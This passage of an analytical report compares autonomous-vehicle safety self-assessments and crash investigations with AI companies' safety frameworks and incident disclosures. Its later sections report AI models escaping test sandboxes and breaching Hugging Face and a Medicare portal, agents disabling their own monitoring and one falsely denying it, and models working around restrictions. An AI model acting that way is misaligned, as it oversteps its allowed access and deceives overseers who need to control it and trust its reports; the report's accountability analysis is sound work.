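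Motional also reports more than 2 million autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident". The claim is specific, and outsiders can partly check it against crash reports. But Motional does not state who determined fault, and a car that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind may not be legally at fault.

Motional warns near the front of its VSSA that its practices may evolve and that the document "may not fully align with current practices". The warning is honest, and most companies say less about the age of their documents. But it weakens the document's other claims, because Motional can cite it in response to any evidence that contradicts them.

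The most detailed recent publication is Zoox's framework for its safety case, which is not a VSSA. Zoox published it in August 2026, as it began charging for rides in Las Vegas. The company says it predicts how many miles its robotaxis will drive per collision, per injury and per death (Zoox, 2026). The estimate adds up the risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operation of the fleet, including mistakes by the remote staff who advise the cars. Zoox then compares the result with human drivers, using published federal data adjusted for the speeds of the roads its robotaxis use. The company approves a change to software, hardware or procedures only if the estimate meets its targets.

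The data behind the human benchmark are public, so an outside researcher could rebuild it, at least roughly, and argue about the adjustments. Zoox concedes that this kind of rate misses rare emergencies, so it runs separate simulated tests in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as an ordinary driver.

Zoox's target is to be "significantly safer" than human drivers, but as The Next Web pointed out, it neither defines that phrase nor gives its current estimate. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles on the same roads, Zoox could set its target at one per 1.1 million miles or one per 5 million, and either would fit the published text.

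The estimate also rests on limited driving. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of this work, said in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that 3 million miles on the road had given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That mileage could plausibly support high confidence about collisions, which are fairly common, but it can't by itself do so for deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each traffic death, and even a perfect record over 3 million miles would not statistically rule out a death rate dozens of times worse. Zoox has to rely on simulation to estimate deaths, and outsiders can't inspect the simulator.

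### The case for the documents as they are

NHTSA has described VSSAs as a way for companies to "showcase" their approach to safety, though critics have mostly judged them as technical evidence. Waymo (2017) announced its first report as part of a public education effort it had helped launch that week. As public education, the report is quite good, and most passengers would get more from it than from a fault-tree analysis. It explains in plain language what the sensors do, why the company gave up on a system that needed a human to take over at short notice, and how a passenger can reach support staff.

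Companies also have legitimate secrets. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems*, the agency held a public meeting in October 2017 to hear what made disclosure difficult for them. A full list of the situations a car handles badly would help competitors, and a detailed account of its cybersecurity would help attackers. But secrecy does not explain some of the other gaps well, since a competitor gains nothing from knowing how long a company keeps its crash recordings.

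The government defended leaving the contents of the assessments open. Heidi King, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, argued in 2018 that a voluntary approach suited a developing technology because "a need to regulate hasn't been demonstrated". A required number could also have misled people. California's disengagement counts, for example, partly reflect how cautious the test drivers are. But King's argument was about whether to compel companies, and NHTSA could have invited test results in its template while leaving every company free to decline.

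The documents' main strength is that some companies state operating limits, which outsiders can check. BMW wrote that its system would work only on limited-access highways. Waymo wrote that passengers can't choose a destination outside the approved area, and that a car will stop safely if a sudden snowstorm makes driving unsafe. A rider can test the destination limit on a phone, and a state official can ask about both of Waymo's claims before issuing a permit.

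The level of detail varies. Waymo names the kinds of operating limits, such as speed range, weather and time of day, but gives no values for them in that section, and it labels the accompanying map "For illustrative purposes only". Police officers and firefighters would do better with the separate guides that companies write for them. Zoox's guide (2025) gives a phone number for the company and explains that responders can also talk to a remote operator through the audio system on the robotaxi's doors.

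## What accident and incident investigations revealed

Readers of a VSSA have to take the company's word for most of it. Crash investigators can obtain recordings, read internal records and interview staff, so their reports offer the best chance to compare a company's public account with how the company actually operated. Investigators can establish in detail how one company failed, but they cannot show how typical the failure was, because nobody conducts a comparable inquiry at companies that had no crash.

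### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB investigated for 20 months, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers both the software and Uber itself.

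Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet the company's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and their operators had sometimes encountered people doing that.

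The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, to allow for false alarms and let the human operator take over. After that second it still did not brake fully, because Uber had set it to do so only if braking could prevent the crash, not just to reduce its severity. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

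The operator was the only remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It found that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's inadequate safety culture led to several contributing causes.

No outsider could have reached the investigators' findings on safety culture. Uber banned operators from using phones and had installed a camera facing the operator in its test cars, but supervisors told investigators they rarely watched the video. Uber could not document how often it made spot checks, and acknowledged that the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. These occasional checks still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed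 nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. Its policy required drug tests before hiring and after a crash, but the operator never took one.

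Eighteen violations found in infrequent checks suggest that the problem at Uber went well beyond one person. It is unknown whether other companies watched their operators more closely in 2018. The NTSB noted that Uber was one of many developers testing on public roads, but it examined only Uber's records.

### What Uber had told the public

Uber had not published a VSSA when the crash happened, although NHTSA's guidance had been out for six months. It published one on 2 November 2018, more than seven months after the crash and seven weeks before it resumed testing on public roads. Arizona did not ask for a safety statement from companies that kept a person in the car, so Uber had not filed one with the state either.

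There is therefore no earlier VSSA to compare with the NTSB's findings, but NHTSA's guidance suggests what one could have contained. Safety culture is not among its 12 elements, and NHTSA only encouraged companies "to consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate to incorporate driver engagement monitoring". Uber could have accurately written that it trained its operators for three weeks, banned phones, filmed operators at work and checked the video, and most readers would have found this reassuring.

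Uber did not disclose how often anyone watched the video. If it had stated how many hours of footage its supervisors reviewed each month, a state official could have asked to see the log. Uber recorded only the checks that found an infraction, so it would have had to start logging every review before it could state a monthly figure.

The VSSA Uber published was one of two that the Eno Center singled out for praise. By the time testing resumed, Uber had put a second person back in each car, set up a separate safety department and installed cameras that alert a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB concluded that the new monitoring and the second operator began to address the failures in oversight. Uber's document may well have described a much more careful company than the one testing in Tempe. However, a company has the most reason to write a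 good safety document just after a fatal crash, so a thorough VSSA is not evidence of a good safety record.

An earlier, minor crash involving a driverless shuttle on its first day of operation in Las Vegas allows a more direct comparison. The operator, Keolis, had to file a declaration with NHTSA to import a vehicle without a steering wheel. Keolis stated that a trained attendant would always be aboard, positioned to take control if necessary, and that the vehicle was fully equipped for manual operation. NTSB (2021) reported that the manual controller was not within the attendant's easy reach, which made it harder for him to take over before the crash.

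The declaration made a claim specific enough to check, and it was wrong. A look inside the shuttle could have revealed the error, but it came to light only because the shuttle crashed. The NTSB cited both cases when it told NHTSA that the agency's view of companies as carefully managing risk before testing on public roads was "probably unrealistic". Two crashes are weak evidence about a whole industry, but they do show that NHTSA could not safely assume such care from what companies had told it.

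### The NTSB's recommendations and NHTSA's reply

By the time of its Tempe report, the NTSB had counted 16 published voluntary safety self-assessments, while 62 developers had permits to test in California alone. The documents varied widely in detail and in the subjects they covered. The NTSB said this was because companies did not have to write them, the guidance was cursory, and NHTSA did not assess the results.

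It made two recommendations to NHTSA, which NTSB (2019) sent to the agency's acting administrator, James Owens, on 11 December:

- **H-19-47:** make safety self-assessments compulsory for every company that is testing a developmental system on public roads or plans to do so.
- **H-19-48:** evaluate those self-assessments on a continuing basis and determine whether they include appropriate safeguards, including adequate monitoring of the operator where there is one.

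The NTSB also expected states to benefit. A state without its own engineers could have relied on NHTSA's evaluation when deciding whether to let a company test its vehicles.

Owens declined both recommendations for the time being in his reply of 6 March 2020 (NHTSA, 2020). He wrote that NHTSA knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the information from a safety perspective. He called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more understanding and agreement.

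This objection is reasonable for grading how well a car perceives its surroundings, since the NTSB itself had acknowledged that a standard measure of that would be hard to develop. It is weaker for checks on human operators. An evaluator can ask how often supervisors review video, or whether one person can watch the road while entering notes on a tablet, without an agreed measure of software performance. NHTSA also looked for consensus among the developers, who would have faced the new requirement.

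Pennsylvania was already reviewing companies' safety plans without a consensus on how to assess them. Its transportation department let companies submit a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA) in place of the state's own risk plan, and two did. Six companies applied to test there, and none got immediate approval because state officials asked each for more documents or clarification. The process was voluntary, and the NTSB knew of no comprehensive study of whether state rules like these made testing safer. But the reviews show that officials can find gaps in a safety plan without an agreed way to score it.

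NHTSA asked the NTSB to classify its response as acceptable, but the NTSB had rated it unacceptable by February 2021. Both recommendations were still classified as "Open – Unacceptable Response" in April 2026, according to NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. A related 2020 recommendation, that NHTSA evaluate how well companies' self-assessments deal with school buses, has the same status. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy was again pressing the Tempe recommendations when NHTSA renewed the VSSA in 2025.

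The NTSB now describes voluntary safety self-assessments as having "very limited benefit". In *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, it explains that many "lack meaningful safety or technical information" because they are voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate them. This judgment comes from experienced investigators and fits what other critical readers have found, but it is a general one. The NTSB has not shown that companies with better self-assessments crash less, or that mandatory self-assessments would be more honest.

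The recommendations are also dated because they apply to developmental systems being tested, and a robotaxi company could argue that a paid service with no human driver is no longer a test. A rule written today would need to cover commercial services explicitly.

### What Cruise told regulators about its 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

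A company would normally list pulling out of traffic after a collision as a safeguard in its Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment (VSSA). A reader of an accurate description would have learned that the car pulls over, but probably not that it might do so with a person underneath.

The dispute that followed was about what Cruise disclosed. The main account of its internal discussions is an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with one of its regulators, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). By the morning after the crash, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, and the company had told more than 100 employees, including some who were about to brief officials. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video that showed everything and let the "video speak for itself". Its staff did not mention the dragging aloud in their initial meetings with the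 mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In three of the meetings that day, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full.

Cruise showed reporters a shorter version of the video, which ended just before its car hit the woman. At the time, its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that the Cruise car, rather than the human driver, had caused the accident.

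Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging through the video. In Cruise's favor, NHTSA received a full copy the same day, and Cruise employees recalled discussing the dragging openly with the city's police, fire and transport departments. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators who felt misled. It also could not determine conclusively which video Cruise had shown the DMV. The DMV maintained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

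NHTSA's Standing General Order required Cruise to report the crash within one day and send an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order* establishes that Cruise left the dragging out of both reports. Cruise first reported the dragging in an update on 3 November, a month after the crash and ten days after the DMV had suspended its permit. NHTSA said it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).

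Four authorities acted against the company:

| Date | Authority | Complaint about disclosure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Cruise failed to disclose the pullover and dragging | Suspension of its driverless permit |
| June 2024 | CPUC | Cruise withheld information for 15 days | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Two crash reports omitted the dragging | $1.5 million penalty and extra reporting for at least two years |
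| November 2024 | US Attorney's Office | Cruise filed a false record to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The CPUC had also accused Cruise of making misleading public comments about its dealings with the commission. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle. After a CPUC judge asked why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, Cruise agreed to pay the resulting $112,500, the maximum allowed (Claims Journal, 2024).

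The fines total about $2.1 million, which is small for a subsidiary of General Motors. The permit suspension hurt Cruise much more, because it took the company's driverless cars off California's roads. Large layoffs followed the suspension and a recall.

### Why Cruise's omission was punishable

None of these authorities penalized Cruise over a VSSA. NHTSA's case rested on its Standing General Order, which it issued under a federal law that lets it demand reports. Anyone who violates such an order is liable for a civil penalty for each day of the violation. The reporting form asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's car dragged the woman after the initial collision, so the dragging clearly belonged in that description, and handing over the video did not satisfy the duty to describe it.

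The criminal case also depended on Cruise's intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Under its agreement with Cruise, the office can prosecute if the company breaks the terms within three years.

Because VSSAs are voluntary, Cruise could have described the same crash in one and left out the dragging without breaking any reporting rule. Laws against fraud or deceptive advertising might apply to an outright lie in a VSSA, but they would be much harder to use against a company that left out an unflattering fact.

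However, the duty to report crashes candidly begins only after a crash. Before October 2023, the Standing General Order gave Cruise no reason to disclose that its cars might fail to detect a person trapped underneath. A good self-assessment could have covered that kind of weakness, if Cruise knew of it.

NHTSA partly filled this gap for Cruise alone. Under the settlement, the company had to report to the agency every 90 days on:

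- the number of vehicles and miles driven in each zip code;
- material software updates;
- known traffic violations, including ones that its own staff observed; and
- the safety benchmarks it had to meet to keep operating or expand, and those that would make it cut back.

These reports would answer many questions that VSSAs do not, but under the settlement Cruise had to send them only to NHTSA and did not have to publish them. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details about the driving system to four of them. All four crashes were at low speed and caused no severe injuries, and the gaps in the reports might have gone unnoticed without the October crash.

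### The Hugging Face intrusion

The AI industry has no equivalent of the NTSB, so the public mostly learns about AI companies' failures from the companies themselves or from those harmed. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools for developers, during an internal OpenAI test of how well the models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that would normally stop them. The models escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. According to OpenAI, they inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

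KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. Hugging Face described an automated campaign of more than 17,000 actions. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later, when it disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It was still unclear then whether the models had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. OpenAI said it had informed law enforcement and other authorities.

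The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, the victim, but it was OpenAI that publicly traced it to OpenAI's own test. If OpenAI had not found the connection, or had kept quiet, Hugging Face might have had a hard time identifying the source. A car crash, by contrast, usually leaves a damaged vehicle with a known owner, and often a witness or a police report.

A reader of OpenAI's published framework would have learned little about this danger, because most of the framework's safeguards apply at release. This was an internal test, and at least one of the models was unreleased. Testing without filters is good practice in one respect, because filters can hide what a model can do. A reader who wants companies to measure dangerous abilities properly also needs to know how those companies contain the models during tests.

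California's SB 53 did not require a report of the intrusion. The law gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. KQED reads this duty as covering incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials also concluded that the intrusion fell below the reporting threshold.

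SB 53's reporting threshold, based on injury and catastrophe, keeps out trivial reports but also excludes near misses. An AI system that breaks into another company without hurting anyone may be the best available warning of a worse incident. NHTSA's order, by comparison, had a separate reporting rule for less serious crashes. When an incident does meet SB 53's threshold, the company reports it to a state office, not directly to the public. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED found no comparable public disclosure rule for a company whose AI did the hacking.

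The day before it acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed such containment failures. Outsiders can't tell whether other companies contain their models better, look less carefully for failures or choose not to disclose them.

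### The incident lists that followed

Both companies disclosed much more that autumn. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

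On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), its own account of unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

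Outsiders can verify some of these disclosures better than others. A government agency can check its own website records, but only OpenAI has the evidence of what its agents did to its internal monitoring.

The totals are weak evidence of which company is safer. Nineteen cases could come from a few thousand agent runs or from many millions, and nobody can calculate a rate unless OpenAI publishes the number of runs. A company that searches its logs carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't, so comparing the two companies' lists would penalize whichever searched more carefully.

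In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Cruise omitted information, but it at least had to file its first crash report within a day.

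A similar deadline for AI companies would help only if they noticed incidents promptly. The one-day limit for car crashes starts when the company receives notice of the crash, and SB 53's 15-day limit starts when the company discovers the incident. Crashes tend to be noticed quickly because people get hurt or call the police. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

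## Whether AI companies kept the commitments they published

A frontier safety framework consists largely of promises, so outsiders can test it by comparing what a company promised with what it did next. This requires only two public documents, not a crash, a leak or access to internal records. Two watchdogs, AI Lab Watch and the Midas Project, have used such comparisons to accuse xAI and OpenAI of breaking their policies. A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it, as Anthropic did in 2026.

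### xAI's limit on dishonesty

In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a Risk Management Framework that gave its criterion for deployment as "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" (xAI, 2025). MASK is a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask each question neutrally to find out what the model believes, then ask again with instructions that push it toward a false answer. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

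The framework is dated 20 August. Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK for the coding model but does not mention the limit. xAI suggested that the rate was partly due to its safety training, which teaches the model to answer everything except clearly prohibited requests. It wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

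The mismatch is about as clear a breach as an outsider is likely to find. AI Lab Watch pointed it out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), using only xAI's own documents, and argued that the limit applied to every deployment, whatever the model was for. xAI could defend itself by citing the end of the framework, where it wrote that for some types of release the "expected benefits of model deployment may outweigh the risks" shown by a benchmark. But its example was a release to trusted parties, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 through partner companies and its business service. In the model card, xAI also argued that the risk was low, not that the benefits justified it.

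xAI had not replied by the time AI Lab Watch republished its critique a week later. The Information reported the breach in the week that California's governor signed SB 53. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, told it that xAI was violating its policy "and trying to do so quietly". The law was not yet in force, so it could not apply to the August release.

xAI kept the limit in the edition it wrote in December to comply with SB 53 (xAI, 2025), then dropped it. The framework in force since 30 June 2026 has no numerical limits at all. The MASK criterion is gone, and so is a rule that models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI (2026) now promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If another Grok model scored 71.9 percent tomorrow, an outsider would have nothing to compare the score with.

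AI Lab Watch called xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless", because a model's willingness to lie when instructed is weak evidence of whether it would secretly pursue its own goals. The 50 percent limit on lying was also looser than it looks, because evasive answers don't count as lies. A model can therefore stay under the limit while rarely telling the truth. Grok 2, an older model, lied in 63 percent of cases and answered honestly in only 14 percent.

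Readers could verify whether xAI kept its promise, but they learned little about safety from the promise and more from the breach. xAI had chosen its own test and set a lenient limit, and within a week it released a model that failed the test, without acknowledging the limit. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, concluded that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to its release decisions.

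### What OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project complained that OpenAI lacked safeguards that its safety framework required at that level. California's SB 53 was already in force and required large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the complaint also accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

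The complaint was about safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as a model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging their work. OpenAI had other safeguards against misuse by customers, including account monitoring and identity checks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the commitment in a table that lists each capability threshold, its risks and the safeguards OpenAI will require. For High cybersecurity capability, the table requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition.

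OpenAI wrote in the risks column that a model able to get around monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine the company's control of every other risk. A model with long-range autonomy can carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording of its safeguard requirement was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had that autonomy, so on its reading the requirement did not apply.

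To prove a breach, an outsider would have to establish three things on the Midas Project's reading and four on OpenAI's:

| Condition | What OpenAI disclosed | Can an outsider establish it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model is High in cybersecurity | It could not rule this out, so it treated the model as High | Nearly |
| OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale | It monitors internal use of Codex, but gave no usage figures | Probably |
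| The safeguards fall short of the High standard | Its monitoring would not be adequate for the report the framework calls for | Nearly |
| The model has long-range autonomy (OpenAI's reading only) | It has no robust test and relied on substitutes and expert judgment | No |

OpenAI rated the model High capability as a precaution. It had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking evaluations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI wrote in the system card that the rating activated "the associated safeguards".

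The clause covers use inside OpenAI, where a model might work on research code or the company's own systems. News coverage treated the dispute as one about the public release. OpenAI did not define "large-scale", but it described its monitoring of internal Codex use as a large-scale system and did not claim that the use was small.

OpenAI reviews what its models do internally after they have done it. It acknowledged that this does not prevent harm in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report, which is supposed to show that its protections are sufficient. OpenAI thus came close to conceding that it would have failed the requirement if the requirement had applied.

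**Long-range autonomy.** The dispute therefore depends on whether the autonomy condition in the risks column also limits the safeguards column. The wording favors the Midas Project, because OpenAI did not repeat the condition beside the safeguard. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a model's lack of autonomy as one of five claims it might use to show that a misaligned model is safe. If OpenAI would use lack of autonomy as evidence when it assesses its safeguards, it is odd for the same fact to excuse it from having them. Long before the dispute, at least one reader also took the safeguard to apply without the condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the April 2025 edition, described cybersecurity as "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment".

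OpenAI's reading fits the purpose better. The framework's general rule is that safeguards must reduce "the associated risk", and the risk described in the table arises only with both abilities. The heading over the safeguards also describes them as "guidelines", although the entries below it begin with "require".

A second table is unclear about whether GPT-5.3-Codex required a "misalignment" safeguards report. In it, OpenAI wrote that a model with High capability in any tracked category would require one, which on its own would include GPT-5.3-Codex. But that statement is in the row on long-range autonomy, so it may apply only to models that have long-range autonomy. The column is also headed "Potential response", so the report may not have been a firm requirement.

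Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That is a fair objection, since OpenAI released the model and published the narrower interpretation excusing it on the same day.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy, and the system card has evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, which OpenAI took to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw the model still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI's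 spokesperson said that substitute tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts agreed.

OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that well. The framework did not forbid treating the two differently, because it set no threshold for autonomy.

OpenAI's own admissions come close to proving a breach if the Midas Project's reading is right, but under OpenAI's reading a critic would have to prove that the model had an ability for which OpenAI has neither a threshold nor a robust test. OpenAI could have avoided this dispute by naming a test and a score that would trigger the safeguard, or by writing "for models with or without long-range autonomy".

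OpenAI promised to clarify the clause in later versions. California's Attorney General, whose office could seek penalties, would not confirm or deny an investigation. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Some experts doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The intrusion involved later models, so it doesn't resolve the February dispute, but it was close to the kind of event the clause was meant to prevent.

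### The missing risk tiers for Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it described as focused on "specific regulatory obligations". In it, OpenAI undertook to assess each new model in four categories:

- cyber offense;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation; and
- loss of control.

Each model was to get a risk tier from one to three in every category, with different safeguards for each tier.

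OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of these models' system cards mentions the tiers or has a section for any of the four categories. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year.

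OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It replied that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had assessed the models under the older framework and rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity.

That partly answers the complaint, because the older framework covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and readers of the system cards learn something about those risks. But the Midas Project objected that the framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's escaped models had just illustrated. The framework also does not track manipulation.

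The evidence here is simpler than in the Codex dispute, because anyone can search a system card for a risk tier. The search can't show whether OpenAI assigned tiers but failed to publish them, or never assigned them and so skipped an assessment it had promised to make. OpenAI could clear up most of this by publishing 12 tiers, one for each category in each release, and the date it decided each one. When Fortune reported the complaint, OpenAI denied the accusation and the state had made no finding.

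### Anthropic's third version

The best-known feature of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a commitment to pause. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original 2023 text said that the policy's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI explains that the old policy set out capability levels and the safety and security measures required at each level to keep the risk acceptable.

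Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the company no longer promises to stop on its own if its safeguards fall behind. It now presents the stricter safeguards it thinks the technology needs largely as advice to the whole industry, under the heading "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety." Anthropic also set rules for how outside reviewers of its new Risk Reports are chosen and how much access they get.

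Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to no longer be bound by its own safety pauses, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. In its announcement, Anthropic also cited shortcomings it had found in the policy over more than two years, and presented the new measures as improving transparency and accountability.

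*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, also argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post conceded that people had easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

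One critic replied that Anthropic employees had told them so "on more than a dozen occasions" and explicitly invited them to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

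On the text alone, Anthropic has the better argument, since the policy allowed the company to amend it. But outsiders valued the promise as a prediction of what Anthropic would do under pressure, and that prediction was wrong. The warning in earlier versions was accurate, but few readers seem to have given it enough weight. In current frameworks, the amendment clause is probably worth reading before the thresholds.

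The timing is harder to interpret. In the same month, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders can't tell from a revised document whether a company dropped a promise because it would soon be hard to keep or because the company had come to think that pausing alone would do no good.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a promise to pause, which was important but hard to check, with less important promises that are easier to check. Outsiders could not easily have shown that Anthropic ought to have paused, because that depended on the company's own tests and its own view of its safeguards. But anyone can see whether a Risk Report has appeared and whether an outside reviewer has signed it.

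Anthropic has kept changing its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0. Anthropic dates each version and includes a changelog, so readers can at least tell what it was promising on a given day.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change.

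### OpenAI's 2025 revision

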